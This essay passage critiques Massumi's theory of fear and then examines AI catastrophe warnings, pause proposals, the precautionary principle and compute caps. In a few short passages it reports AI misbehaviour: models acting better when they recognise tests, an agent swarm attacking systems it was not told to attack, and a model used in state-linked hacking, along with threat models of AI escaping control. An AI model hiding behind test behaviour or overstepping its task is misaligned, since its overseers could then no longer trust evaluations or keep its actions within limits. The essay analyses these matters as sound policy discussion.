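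The evidence that the name outlasted the finding is weaker still. Massumi cites a newspaper article of 10 May 2005, particularly its photo caption, which refers to a chemical alert the week before. If the laboratory took two weeks, nobody yet knew on 10 May that the powder was flour, so the caption can't show that the name survived the discovery. The chapter also claims that coverage ended by presenting the false alarm as an improvement in passenger safety. But in the article he cites, the airport's managers credited the improvement to police officers and guards stationed in the terminal, while responding to a union's complaint about cuts to the fire service.

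He cites no source for the flour, so the incident works better as an illustration of his mechanism than as evidence for it. He says alarms grow as they are retold, and this story seems to have grown in much the same way.

### "If we feel a threat, there was a threat"

Massumi's central proposition is more general than the Montreal case. In *Brian Massumi, Ontopower*, a review of the book, Mateus (2017) states it as "If we feel a threat, there was a threat."

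Massumi distinguishes a threat from a danger. A danger is there or not, whatever anyone feels, while a threat, in his sense, exists in the fear itself. No later discovery can change the fact that people were afraid and acted on it. On this reading the proposition is true, even though people are often afraid of things that can't hurt them. It is also less surprising than it sounds, since it means that fear is real and has real effects.

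In ordinary English, a minister who says "there was a threat" may mean that people were frightened or that someone was about to attack them, and an audience will usually assume the second. Massumi accuses the Bush administration of exploiting this slide from felt fact to ordinary fact. The remedy is to ask which meaning a speaker intends, because only an impending attack justifies sending in the police.

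He also claims that the feeling spreads to harmless things. The flour resembled anthrax in whiteness and texture, so it became part of a frightening event, and he thinks it stayed tainted afterwards. This is hard to believe of flour, since people in Montreal presumably kept baking with it. His other example, Guantánamo Bay, is much stronger. The United States held men there whom it could not put on trial because the evidence against them was too weak, and some of them had merely been in the wrong place in Afghanistan. When reporters asked President Bush in 2007 why the prison was still open, he answered that other countries did not want killers among their people. Massumi comments that being treated as guilty had made these men guilty for practical purposes. Some governments may have had evidence they could not use in court, but the effect on an innocent prisoner was the same.

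### Ruth Leys and the separation of feeling from belief

The theory of feeling behind this argument goes back to Massumi's 1995 essay *The Autonomy of Affect*. He uses "affect" for the intensity of a bodily response before the person recognises it as an emotion or puts it into words. He starts from a German study in which nine-year-old children watched a short film about a man and a melting snowman. One version had no words, another had a factual commentary, and a third had a commentary that named the emotions. The children liked the factual version least and remembered it worst. They also rated the saddest scenes as the most pleasant.

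Massumi inferred a gap between an image's meaning and its effect on people. In a passage reproduced in *Brian Massumi on Affect* (2020), a blogger's selection from the essay, he writes that the strength or duration of the effect is "not logically connected to the content in any straightforward way".

The historian Ruth Leys published the best-known criticism of this approach in 2011. She argued that Massumi and other affect theorists had separated feeling from belief and meaning, and that the experiments they relied on did not justify doing so. One was Benjamin Libet's study of voluntary movement, in which brain activity began a fraction of a second before people were aware of deciding to move. Affect theorists took this to mean that the body acts before the mind has intended anything. Leys objected that this follows only if all thought is conscious. A pianist does not consciously decide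 on each movement of her fingers, but she means to play the piece. The snowman study has a similar weakness, because a child who enjoys a sad scene has presumably understood that it is sad.

Leys also raised a political objection. People who disagree about whether a powder is dangerous can settle it with a test, but if they merely have different feelings, and those feelings do not depend on what they believe, they have nothing to argue about.

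The political theorist William Connolly, one of the writers she criticized, replied later that year. He held that thought and feeling are layered, with quick bodily reactions already containing rudimentary judgements that slower reflection can develop or change. In his view, affect can therefore come before conscious thought and still carry meaning. Massumi had made a similar qualification in 1995, denying that the gap meant there was no connection.

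This defence works, but it concedes a lot, because a reaction that contains a judgement can be mistaken, and other people can correct it. The airport alert also suggests that fear involves judgement. The powder was frightening in 2005 because people knew about the anthrax letters, and nobody panics at the same powder in a bakery. This leaves Massumi's account with the more ordinary observation that fear often outlasts its correction, and that repetition helps it last. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people tend to rate a statement as truer when they have heard it before. That effect works through belief and doesn't require feeling to be independent of meaning.

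### True alarms and false ones

Massumi's term "affective fact" can apply to real threats as well as false alarms, though his examples are mostly false alarms. Everything he describes at the airport could have happened in the same way if the powder had been anthrax.

Massumi explains how a warning gains force, but this doesn't show whether the warning is correct. His chapter opens with a Quebec newspaper's headline from October 2005, which said that the next pandemic did not exist yet and ran above a large picture of a chicken. He lists avian flu with SARS and the millennium bug among threats that merged into a general atmosphere of fear. A pandemic did come in 2020, from a different virus, and places that had strengthened their defences after SARS, such as Taiwan, benefited from having done so. The millennium bug passed quietly, partly because programmers had spent years fixing it. Massumi's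 description applies equally well to the pandemic warning that came true, the millennium bug warning that people heeded in time, and the alert over flour at the Montreal airport.

Massumi is also too quick to conclude that alarms cannot be tested for truth. American airports had 118 evacuations in 2003 and 276 in 2004, none connected with an actual attempted terrorist attack. He treats these figures as a sign that threats multiply themselves, but a sensible policy towards a rare danger could equally have produced them.

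Suppose a suspicious powder has a probability p of being dangerous, responding to it costs C, and responding at once would save L if the powder were dangerous. Responding is worthwhile when p × L is greater than C. If a response costs $100,000 and would save $500 million, it is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 1 in 5,000. An official who responded only to powders right at that threshold would be acting reasonably, even with about 4,999 false alarms for every true one.

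That does not justify the 276 evacuations, because the real chance may have been far below any such threshold. But it does mean that someone can check whether officials are reacting to the right signs. A few hundred false alarms, unlike one, are good evidence about this if there is a record of what triggered each and the expense and disruption it caused.

### Warnings about AI catastrophe

Some warnings of AI catastrophe have the features Massumi describes, though he did not write about them. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it. The statement contained no argument, and its force came almost entirely from its signatories and from the press repeating it. Within six months Britain had hosted an international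 summit on AI safety.

Some critics think governments were responding to a story. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of the probability of extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire from many past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from well-tested physics. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable events or established theory to work from, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard their percentages as guesses. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and other critics of large language models argued in 2023 that talk of hypothetical future minds distracted people from harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers.

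The complaint about evidence was stronger in 2023 than it is now. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, reported that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It also reported that models had become better at distinguishing tests from real use. Incidents of misuse have been recorded too. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its model Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Claude did most of the work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded.

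These findings show that the concern rests on more than feeling, but they don't support every warning equally. A model that helps a hacker break into a company has not shown any tendency to escape human control, even though people call both dangers "AI risk". Massumi's point about contagion explains how evidence for a modest danger can make an extreme one more convincing merely because the two share a name, as the flour shared a colour with anthrax. Evidence of hacking ability is still relevant to the extreme warning, since an AI system that took power would presumably need to be good at breaking into computers, but it supports only that step of the argument.

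The philosopher Seth Lazar offers a way to think ahead without settling the most extreme question. In *Frontier AI Ethics*, a 2024 essay for the magazine Aeon, he asked what would follow if developers connected language models to other software so that the models could act for people, for example as companions or as go-betweens with the rest of the digital world. Engineers were already trying to build such systems. This is still anticipation, but it is somewhat disciplined because it starts from a technical step that other people can examine. A reader who thought the step impossible could explain why. Within about a year, companies were selling agents of roughly this kind.

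Warnings about AI differ a good deal in how far anyone can test them.

| Warning | What could refute it | What a reassuring result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| This model greatly helps a novice make a pathogen | A trial in which novices with the model do no better than novices without it | Later models |
| AI will be able to do a novice's laboratory work by a stated year | The year passes and it cannot | Nothing, unless the forecaster moves the date |
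| This model behaves well only because it recognises tests | Evidence from inside the model, or from use it takes to be real | Almost everything, if the only evidence is good behaviour in tests |
| Some future AI will escape human control | No result from any present system | The whole warning |

The warning about a model that recognises tests most resembles the case against Saddam Hussein, because bad behaviour is taken to mean that the model is dangerous and good behaviour that it is hiding something. But researchers have found ways to test this suspicion. In 2025, Anthropic suppressed the activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test, and the model then misbehaved somewhat more often in some settings. If the suppression had made no difference, that would have been evidence against the warning, and anyone who dismissed that evidence too would no longer be making a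 claim about the model.

No experiment on today's systems can refute the warning that some future AI will escape control, but that doesn't make the warning false. Nobody could have tested a warning about nuclear weapons in 1930 either, and the physics that made it worth heeding came later that decade. People who give such a warning have to rely on argument, and they can make the argument easier to assess by breaking it into steps and stating which observations would make each step less likely. If they would give the same warning whatever they observed, something other than evidence makes it persuasive.

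Reassurance can work in the same way. Massumi recalls that, among their first requests to the public after the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials asked people to keep shopping, because they feared that a loss of confidence would cause a recession. Confidence is also a feeling, and people can repeat "AI is only a tool" as often as any warning. If a developer promises that its next model will be safe but cannot name a test result that would make it withhold the model, it is also asking the public to trust a feeling.

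## Pauses on AI development

A development pause is a temporary or conditional halt to building more capable AI systems. Campaigners have been calling for one since 2023. Anderson lists moratoriums on new technologies first among his examples of precaution, and pauses are mostly easy to classify that way. But the proposals have very different terms, and for some of them it is hard to say what would end the pause.

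### From six months to an open-ended prohibition

The best-known call for a pause is *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. More than 30,000 signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols so that any system built under them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

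The proposed pause, which did not take place, was narrower than many people assumed. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research could continue and that companies could keep selling the systems they already had. Fortune (2023) noted that the signatories had not explained how anyone would verify compliance.

The Future of Life Institute's next proposal, the *Statement on Superintelligence* of October 2025, is a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, which its preamble describes as AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would have no set end date, and governments would lift it only once scientists broadly agreed that the work "will be done safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported the work.

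In 2023 the signatories used an existing model as the threshold, so a laboratory could tell roughly whether it was about to exceed it. The 2025 Statement's threshold was superintelligence, which nobody had built, and the Statement includes no test for when a company has moved from improving an assistant to building a superintelligence.

The call for a ban on AI superintelligence had unusually wide support. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also named Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, as a supporter. The Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter counted five Nobel laureates among the signatories, and the Future of Life Institute has since listed about 134,000 signatures.

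### The calls of 2026

In March 2026 a coalition that included the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers and the Congress of Christian Leaders endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026). As quoted on the campaign page *Say No To Reckless AI*, the declaration repeats the Statement's prohibition with one small change. Scientists have to agree that superintelligence "can be done" safely, rather than that it "will be done" safely. This condition is easier to meet, because a scientist might think safe development is possible and still expect a hurried company to develop it unsafely.

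In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies made a milder request. They signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which calls for American support for an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to use those tools yet.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September. He argued that companies must improve their models more slowly, partly because AI was speeding up AI research. He also cited an incident involving OpenAI and the software company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed a waiting period before companies use a new model to improve the next one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic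 CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Anthropic would try a 14-day waiting period and had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. In February, the company had dropped its earlier commitment to pause unilaterally.

OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made their own proposal on the same day, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios column. They wanted shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence.

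Others wanted an actual stop. Constantin (2026) reported in November, in *DealBook AGI panel*, that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had called for a pause on training frontier models. Eli Lifland (2026), writing on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, set out terms for a pause in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Team Human's petition *#TeamHuman*, led by online creators with a combined 300 million subscribers, calls for "a global slowdown through international agreements" without specifying the details.

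| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | What would lift it |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Development of superintelligence | No fixed term | Scientific consensus that it can be safe, and public buy-in |
| Amodei's waiting period | Use of a much more capable new model to improve later ones | 60 to 90 days at first | The period ends, unless an agency extends it |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | Building AI beyond each agreed threshold | No fixed term | Laboratories prove their safeguards |
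| Lifland's pause | AI research and development | Until countries agree on a slowdown | An agreement, or a failed negotiation with a China determined to race |

Lifland also estimated how long the milder measures would delay the full automation of AI research. In his group's model, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days delays it by about two months, and Anthropic's 14 days, if it kept to them throughout, would delay it by about two weeks. The six-week training delay adds only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These are medians from a model of something that has never happened, so the exact figures deserve little trust. The comparison between them is more useful, because it shows that a company that delays one step while the rest of its work continues may lose much less time than the length of the delay.

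### Where the precautionary principle came from

The reasoning behind all these proposals predates AI. In the 1970s West German officials adopted the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, a principle of foresight, or of taking care before acting. In the early 1980s German forests were dying, and scientists disagreed about how much air pollution was responsible. The government applied this principle in 1983, ordering large power stations to cut their sulphur emissions before the scientists had agreed. The countries around the North Sea applied the same reasoning to marine pollution in 1987, and in 1992 governments wrote it into the Rio Declaration on the environment and the United Nations climate convention.

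Article 3.3 of the climate convention calls on the parties to take "precautionary measures to anticipate, prevent or minimize" the causes of climate change. Where the damage could be serious or irreversible, "lack of full scientific certainty should not be used as a reason" for postponing these measures. They should also be cost-effective, so that the world benefits "at the lowest possible cost". The article does not specify how probable the damage has to be.

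In a 2002 essay, the French philosopher François Ewald explained what was new about precaution. Nineteenth-century liberals had expected people to provide for their own bad luck. Twentieth-century welfare states treated accidents as something statisticians could count and insurance could cover. An insurer can estimate roughly how many workers will lose a hand without knowing which ones, and money makes up for some of the loss. Ewald thought precaution was meant for cases where insurance fails because nobody can estimate the odds and no payment could repair the damage.

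Ewald compared the cautious official to Descartes, who imagined that a malicious demon might be deceiving him about everything. The official has to consider the worst possibility even though she only suspects it. In a phrase that Anderson takes from Ewald, the threat can be "apprehended without being assessed". People therefore become answerable for what they should have suspected as well as for what they knew. This way of thinking is unnecessary for most AI accidents. An insurer can price the risk that a chatbot gives a customer the wrong refund, but nobody can insure against human extinction, because no one would be left to pay.

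### Weak and strong versions

Article 3.3 is a weak version of the precautionary principle, because it removes one excuse for doing nothing but leaves governments to decide what to do. Removing that excuse still matters. In 1991, when the evidence on climate change was thinner, Vanuatu's ambassador to the United Nations said "The proof, we fear, will kill us" to explain why small island states could not wait for proof.

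A strong version of the precautionary principle forbids an activity until someone shows that it is safe. The World Charter for Nature, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1982, states that "the activities should not proceed" where people do not fully understand the possible harm. The 2023 letter and the 2025 Statement also take the strong version, since under either one development would resume only after evidence of safety.

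The letter seems inconsistent about how strong a version of precaution it calls for. It cites, as a precedent for "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", an international guideline under which AI systems should not "pose unreasonable safety risk". That is a much lower standard, since most people find the risk from a car reasonable, but nobody could show beyond a reasonable doubt that a car will never hurt anyone.

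Any precautionary measure has to come before the damage becomes irreversible, and with AI nobody knows when that is. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) compares the industry to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He thought Amodei's first essay amounted to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver needed to stop. After the second essay, he decided it amounted to slowing only to 85.

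The comparison is good, but it assumes the driver will get no warning. Slowing down is enough if he can see the edge a few metres ahead and brake in time. Amodei evidently expects such a warning, since he believes evaluators and better methods of examining models would reveal serious trouble early. Häggström's conclusion follows if a dangerous model could hide the trouble, or if one step in capability could take a laboratory from a safe model to an uncontrollable one.

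Precautionary measures must also be proportionate to the threat. The European Commission's guidance of 2000 requires this, and requires that the measures be open to review as new evidence comes in. Prohibiting only superintelligence would sacrifice much less today than halting all AI research, so it needs less evidence. Proportionality also depends on who bears the burden. Ya Libnan quotes David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who objected that the audits and assessments in Amodei's plan are fixed costs that large laboratories can absorb and small companies cannot.

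### Whether international law already requires action

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI's threat to human existence. They claim that precaution has become a general principle of international law and now applies to health and dangerous technologies as well as the environment. Under this principle, they argue, disagreement among scientists does not excuse inaction on a risk of extinction, because the risk is serious and irreversible. They connect the principle to the right to life, which human rights treaties oblige states to protect. Courts that can hear complaints under those treaties already exist.

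Proposals to pause AI development have some good legal precedents. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that states must act with care wherever there are "plausible indications of potential risks" from seabed mining. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights relied on the precautionary principle in ruling against Romania, which had not seriously assessed the dangers of an industrial site or told the public about them.

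The first step is the weakest, because precaution's legal standing outside environmental law is still disputed. A World Trade Organization panel observed in 2006 that no international court had authoritatively recognised it as a general principle of law. Druzin and his co-authors also want developers to carry the burden of proof, since they know most about their own products. They admit that this reading of precaution lacks enough international support, and the International Court of Justice declined to adopt it in its 2010 ruling on pulp mills.

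Even if the whole argument succeeds, it establishes only a duty to regulate, which is much weaker than a duty to pause. A government could probably fulfil the duty to regulate by assessing the risk, sharing information with other governments and requiring safeguards. The principle may be more useful as a defence. If a country banned some kind of AI product and another country challenged the ban under trade law, the first could cite a 2001 WTO ruling on asbestos, which allows a government to rely on respected scientists who hold a minority view.

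### Expected value and the worst case

Precaution differs from ordinary risk calculation. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that an AI catastrophe would cause 1,000 units of harm, and that a pause would cause 10 but remove the risk entirely.

Someone who goes by expected value pauses only if the chance of catastrophe is above 1 percent, because only then does that chance times the loss of 1,000 exceed the loss of 10 from pausing. Someone who follows a worst-case rule compares only the worst result of each choice, a loss of 1,000 without the pause and 10 with it, and so pauses whenever the chance of catastrophe is above zero.

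| Chance of catastrophe | Expected loss without the pause | Choice by expected value | Choice by the worst-case rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | Build | Pause |
| 1% | 10 | Either | Pause |
| 5% | 50 | Pause | Pause |

The worst-case rule seems excessive when the odds are small. At one chance in a million, following it means giving up 10 units to avoid an expected loss of 0.001. The weakness of expected value is that it requires a probability. If we can only say that the chance is between 0.1 and 20 percent, the expected loss is anywhere from 1 to 200 units, so we can't tell whether avoiding it is worth giving up 10.

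Precaution is meant for this situation. A precautionary decision-maker leans towards a pause, without claiming to know the odds, because an unnecessary pause loses 10 while a mistaken decision to build loses 1,000. Unlike someone following the worst-case rule, she wants some evidence that the danger is real, and she would choose a measure that loses less than a pause if it worked as well.

The example also assumes that the pause removes the risk, which no real pause would do. If it removed half the risk, the probability of catastrophe above which expected value favours a pause would rise from 1 to 2 percent. Anyone who strictly followed the worst-case rule would now refuse to pause, because the worst result with a pause would be a catastrophe plus the cost of the pause, or 1,010, against 1,000 without it. Campaigners who rely on the worst case alone therefore have a weaker argument than they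 may think. They need to show that a pause would make the catastrophe less likely, which means arguing about probability.

How much a pause reduces the risk depends on what people do with the time. For this reason, Amodei thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023. The models of that time could not act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree, and he compares looking for alignment problems in them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He regards current models as a rich source of evidence about what goes wrong, and thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. But researchers could also study these models during a full halt, so his argument about time supports stopping as well as slowing down. His case against stopping has to rest on his other reasons, chiefly the benefits of AI and the risk that authoritarian states would build it first.

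### Cass Sunstein's objection

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong precautionary principle is self-defeating. Every option carries risks, so a person who applied the principle consistently would have to reject them all, including inaction. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market until its maker proves it safe protects patients from side effects, but some people die whom the drug would have saved. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks.

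Pausing AI development could also lead to deaths. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it, and he expects AI to help cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a great many people would die because of a pause of several years, though nobody could identify them. By Sunstein's reasoning, someone who demands proof that AI is safe should also demand proof that a pause is safe, though nobody can prove either.

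The usual reply is to confine the principle to catastrophic or irreversible harm. Sunstein accepts much of this. Druzin and colleagues point out that he proposed an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for dangers whose probability nobody can estimate, and thought a large margin of safety made sense for them. The scale of the harm matters more than its irreversibility, because every death is irreversible, including the death of a patient who waited for a cure. A pause would delay cures until it was too late for some people, but if AI wiped out humanity, the cures would be lost as well.

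This answers the objection about cures, but opponents of a pause also predict catastrophes. Amodei fears that a dictatorship would build powerful AI first. Max Hodak, who runs a brain-implant company, told the same DealBook panel that enforcing a ban on training would take "an exhaustive surveillance state". If these outcomes also count as catastrophic, the Anti-Catastrophe Principle applies to both pausing and continuing, and the deadlock returns.

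The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a partial solution in 2006. He argued that a worst-case rule makes sense only if the threatened outcomes are realistic, nobody has reliable probabilities for them, and people care relatively little about what they would gain by taking the risk. The first condition is useful because both sides have to support their predictions with evidence. Hodak's prediction, for example, depends on how many places could train a frontier model and how easily inspectors could find them. A treaty drafted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, would rely on limits to training computation for this purpose. Gardiner's last condition is harder to satisfy, because a person with a fatal illness cares a great deal about what AI might achieve.

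Sunstein also wanted regulators to use the least costly measure that works. To justify a pause by that standard, even someone who accepts the catastrophic risk must show that independent audits or a waiting period would not be enough.

### What could lift a pause

Proposals for a pause fairly clearly count as precaution on three of the four questions. They would act after people have named the threat but before the system in question exists, and they would halt or constrain a process from outside. Enforcement might create new inspectorates, but only as a means to the halt, as the carbon market is a means to lower emissions. The fourth question, how definite the threat is, has a less clear answer. Druzin and his co-authors place the threat among the risks whose existence scientists dispute, though the attacks by AI agents in 2026 gave investigators something specific to examine.

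The proposals differ most on what would end a pause. The 2023 proposal called for a pause of at least six months but named no finding that would end or extend it. It cited earlier pauses on other technologies, including experiments that make viruses more dangerous. The American government stopped funding some of those experiments in 2014 and resumed in 2017, after it had set up a process for reviewing them. That pause was fully precautionary, because officials halted the work until they had decided what safeguards it needed. The proposal also cited eugenics, which is a poor comparison because few people who oppose eugenics want it to resume once it has been made safe.

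The Statement sets two conditions for lifting the prohibition: scientific consensus on safety, which concerns danger, and public buy-in, which concerns consent. Scientific consensus could in principle come from studying weaker models, from better ways of reading what happens inside them, or from mathematical proofs about how they behave. But the Statement does not specify whose agreement counts or how broad it must be. If the only convincing evidence that a superintelligence is safe would come from building one, the prohibition would block the evidence needed to lift it. A democracy may reasonably insist on public consent, but voters could refuse for reasons unrelated to safety, and then no finding about AI would end the ban.

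Lifland gives more specific conditions for ending a pause. He would hold back dangerous systems until people know with high confidence how to build them safely, but he would restart development earlier if negotiations failed and China was clearly going to race regardless. The second condition concerns a rival government, so intelligence agencies could look for evidence of it. Opponents of a pause should also say what evidence would change their minds. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but he does not say what evidence would persuade the company.

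A pause stops being precautionary and becomes a permanent ban when no finding could end it. This can happen without a change in wording, for instance if officials start to treat good test results as signs of concealment. Such a ban might still be right, as the ban on eugenics is, but its supporters would have to argue that people should not build superintelligence even if it were safe. They would also have to count the losses from every year of the ban. If the pause in the invented example caused a loss of 10 units every year instead of once, the total after a century would be 1,000, as much as the loss from the catastrophe.

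## Caps on the computing power used for training

A pause needs a rule for which work must stop. The 2023 open letter used GPT-4 as its threshold, and the 2025 Statement used superintelligence. A compute cap instead sets a legal limit on the computation a developer may use to train an AI model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the additions and multiplications that a chip performs.

### Estimating training compute

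A language model is built from parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. It learns from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token in the training text, the model's prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

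Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Training one with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens takes about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta released models of both sizes in 2024.

The estimate covers only the main training run, so it leaves out failed experiments and later training. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for any one token, only that fraction counts.

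### Thresholds that trigger duties

Governments already use training compute in law to impose duties, but not to forbid anything. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The training compute of the 70-billion-parameter model is more than a third below this threshold, while that of the 405-billion-parameter model is nearly four times the threshold. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) listed the European threshold as in force in September.

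California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. President Biden's 2023 executive order used the same threshold and required companies to report such training runs to the federal government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A threshold that only triggers extra duties does limited damage if it is set in the wrong place. Under European law, a company whose harmless model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has to do extra testing and paperwork, but it can argue that the model is safe despite its size. A misplaced cap can do more damage, because it either prevents a useful model from being built or permits a dangerous one.

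### MIRI's halt and its draft agreement

Proposals for an international cap go back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023). The most detailed one comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers believe that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, May 2025) called for a worldwide halt to frontier AI development, possibly for decades. Barnett and Scher accepted that governments were not ready to agree to a halt. Their immediate request was for an "Off Switch", meaning the laws, institutions and monitoring equipment that would let governments stop dangerous AI projects if they later decided to. This resembles preparedness because governments would build a capacity they might never use, but its purpose is to prevent the catastrophe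 rather than recover from it.

Six months later, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) set numerical limits for the halt in a draft treaty that the United States and China would lead.

| Computation | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Training from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve the run, which may use only listed methods |
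| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception, for example for medical technology |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Prohibited |

This cap is low. Training the 70-billion-parameter model took six times as much computing power as the cap allows, and its developer would have to stop after about 2.4 trillion tokens instead of 15 trillion. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap. People could keep using existing models of any size.

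To enforce the cap, governments would monitor chips. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility open to inspection. The threshold is 16 because the owner of a smaller, undeclared cluster could exceed the training limits only very slowly. An H100 running at half its top speed performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24.

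Finding the clusters would be difficult. The draft gives each country 120 days to locate and register all of them, but the timetable in its appendix allows two years for clusters with fewer than 100 chips. MIRI concedes in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that clusters of 16 chips probably can't be monitored reliably. Larger hidden clusters matter more, because 1,000 H100s could reach the cap in 12 days. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

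The draft also restricts research on better ways of training general-purpose models, methods for spreading training across many small sites, and the design and manufacture of more efficient AI chips. An international body would decide which of this work to monitor and which to prohibit, and nobody could fund, publish or teach the prohibited work. Inspectors could interview researchers and track where they work. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal.

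### Why MIRI would limit compute

MIRI would prefer to limit what models can do, but it says nobody can know a model's abilities until after training, when the model may be impossible to contain. A developer can, however, estimate compute before a run begins. More compute also tends to produce a more capable model, and inspectors can check how much a developer is using because frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), Nvidia designs most of these chips, and TSMC makes them with machines that only ASML produces.

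The 10^24 FLOP threshold is much harder to defend than the decision to cap compute. MIRI admits that nobody knows how much computation would produce a superintelligence, and describes the cap as a gamble that 10^24 FLOP is not enough with the methods available when the treaty begins. It set the threshold well below the current frontier because of this uncertainty and because it expected a year or two of technical progress before any treaty took effect.

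### How fast a fixed cap would weaken

As researchers find better training methods and better data, a developer needs less compute to reach the same level of ability, so any fixed cap would weaken over time.

Estimates of how quickly the compute needed for a given performance falls vary widely. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a 2024 study of 231 language models in which it halved every 8.4 months. That is a factor of about 2.7 a year, which Scher and colleagues round to three. More recent estimates are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) found a median factor of about ten a year, but its individual results ranged from 2 to 400 and it describes the method as unreliable. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho also guessed a factor of ten a year, with an 80 percent chance that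 the true figure is between 2 and 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* forecasts a factor of about 20 over the next year.

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of r every year, a cap has to fall by the same factor to keep that ability out of reach. A cap that starts at 10^24 FLOP must be 10^24 ÷ r^t FLOP after t years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cap after one year | Cap after three years | Time until the cap reaches 10^22 |
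|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times (Scher and colleagues) | 3.3 × 10^23 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 4.2 years |
| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 10^23 | 10^21 | 2 years |
| 20 times (MIRI) | 5 × 10^22 | 1.3 × 10^20 | 1.5 years |

If training methods became ten times more efficient each year, the cap would have to fall within three years to an amount of computation that one H100 chip could perform in 12 days. Inspectors would then have to monitor individual chips as well as data centres, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor home computers and think it would be wrong to try. This is their main reason for restricting research, since the cap can stay fixed only if training methods stop improving.

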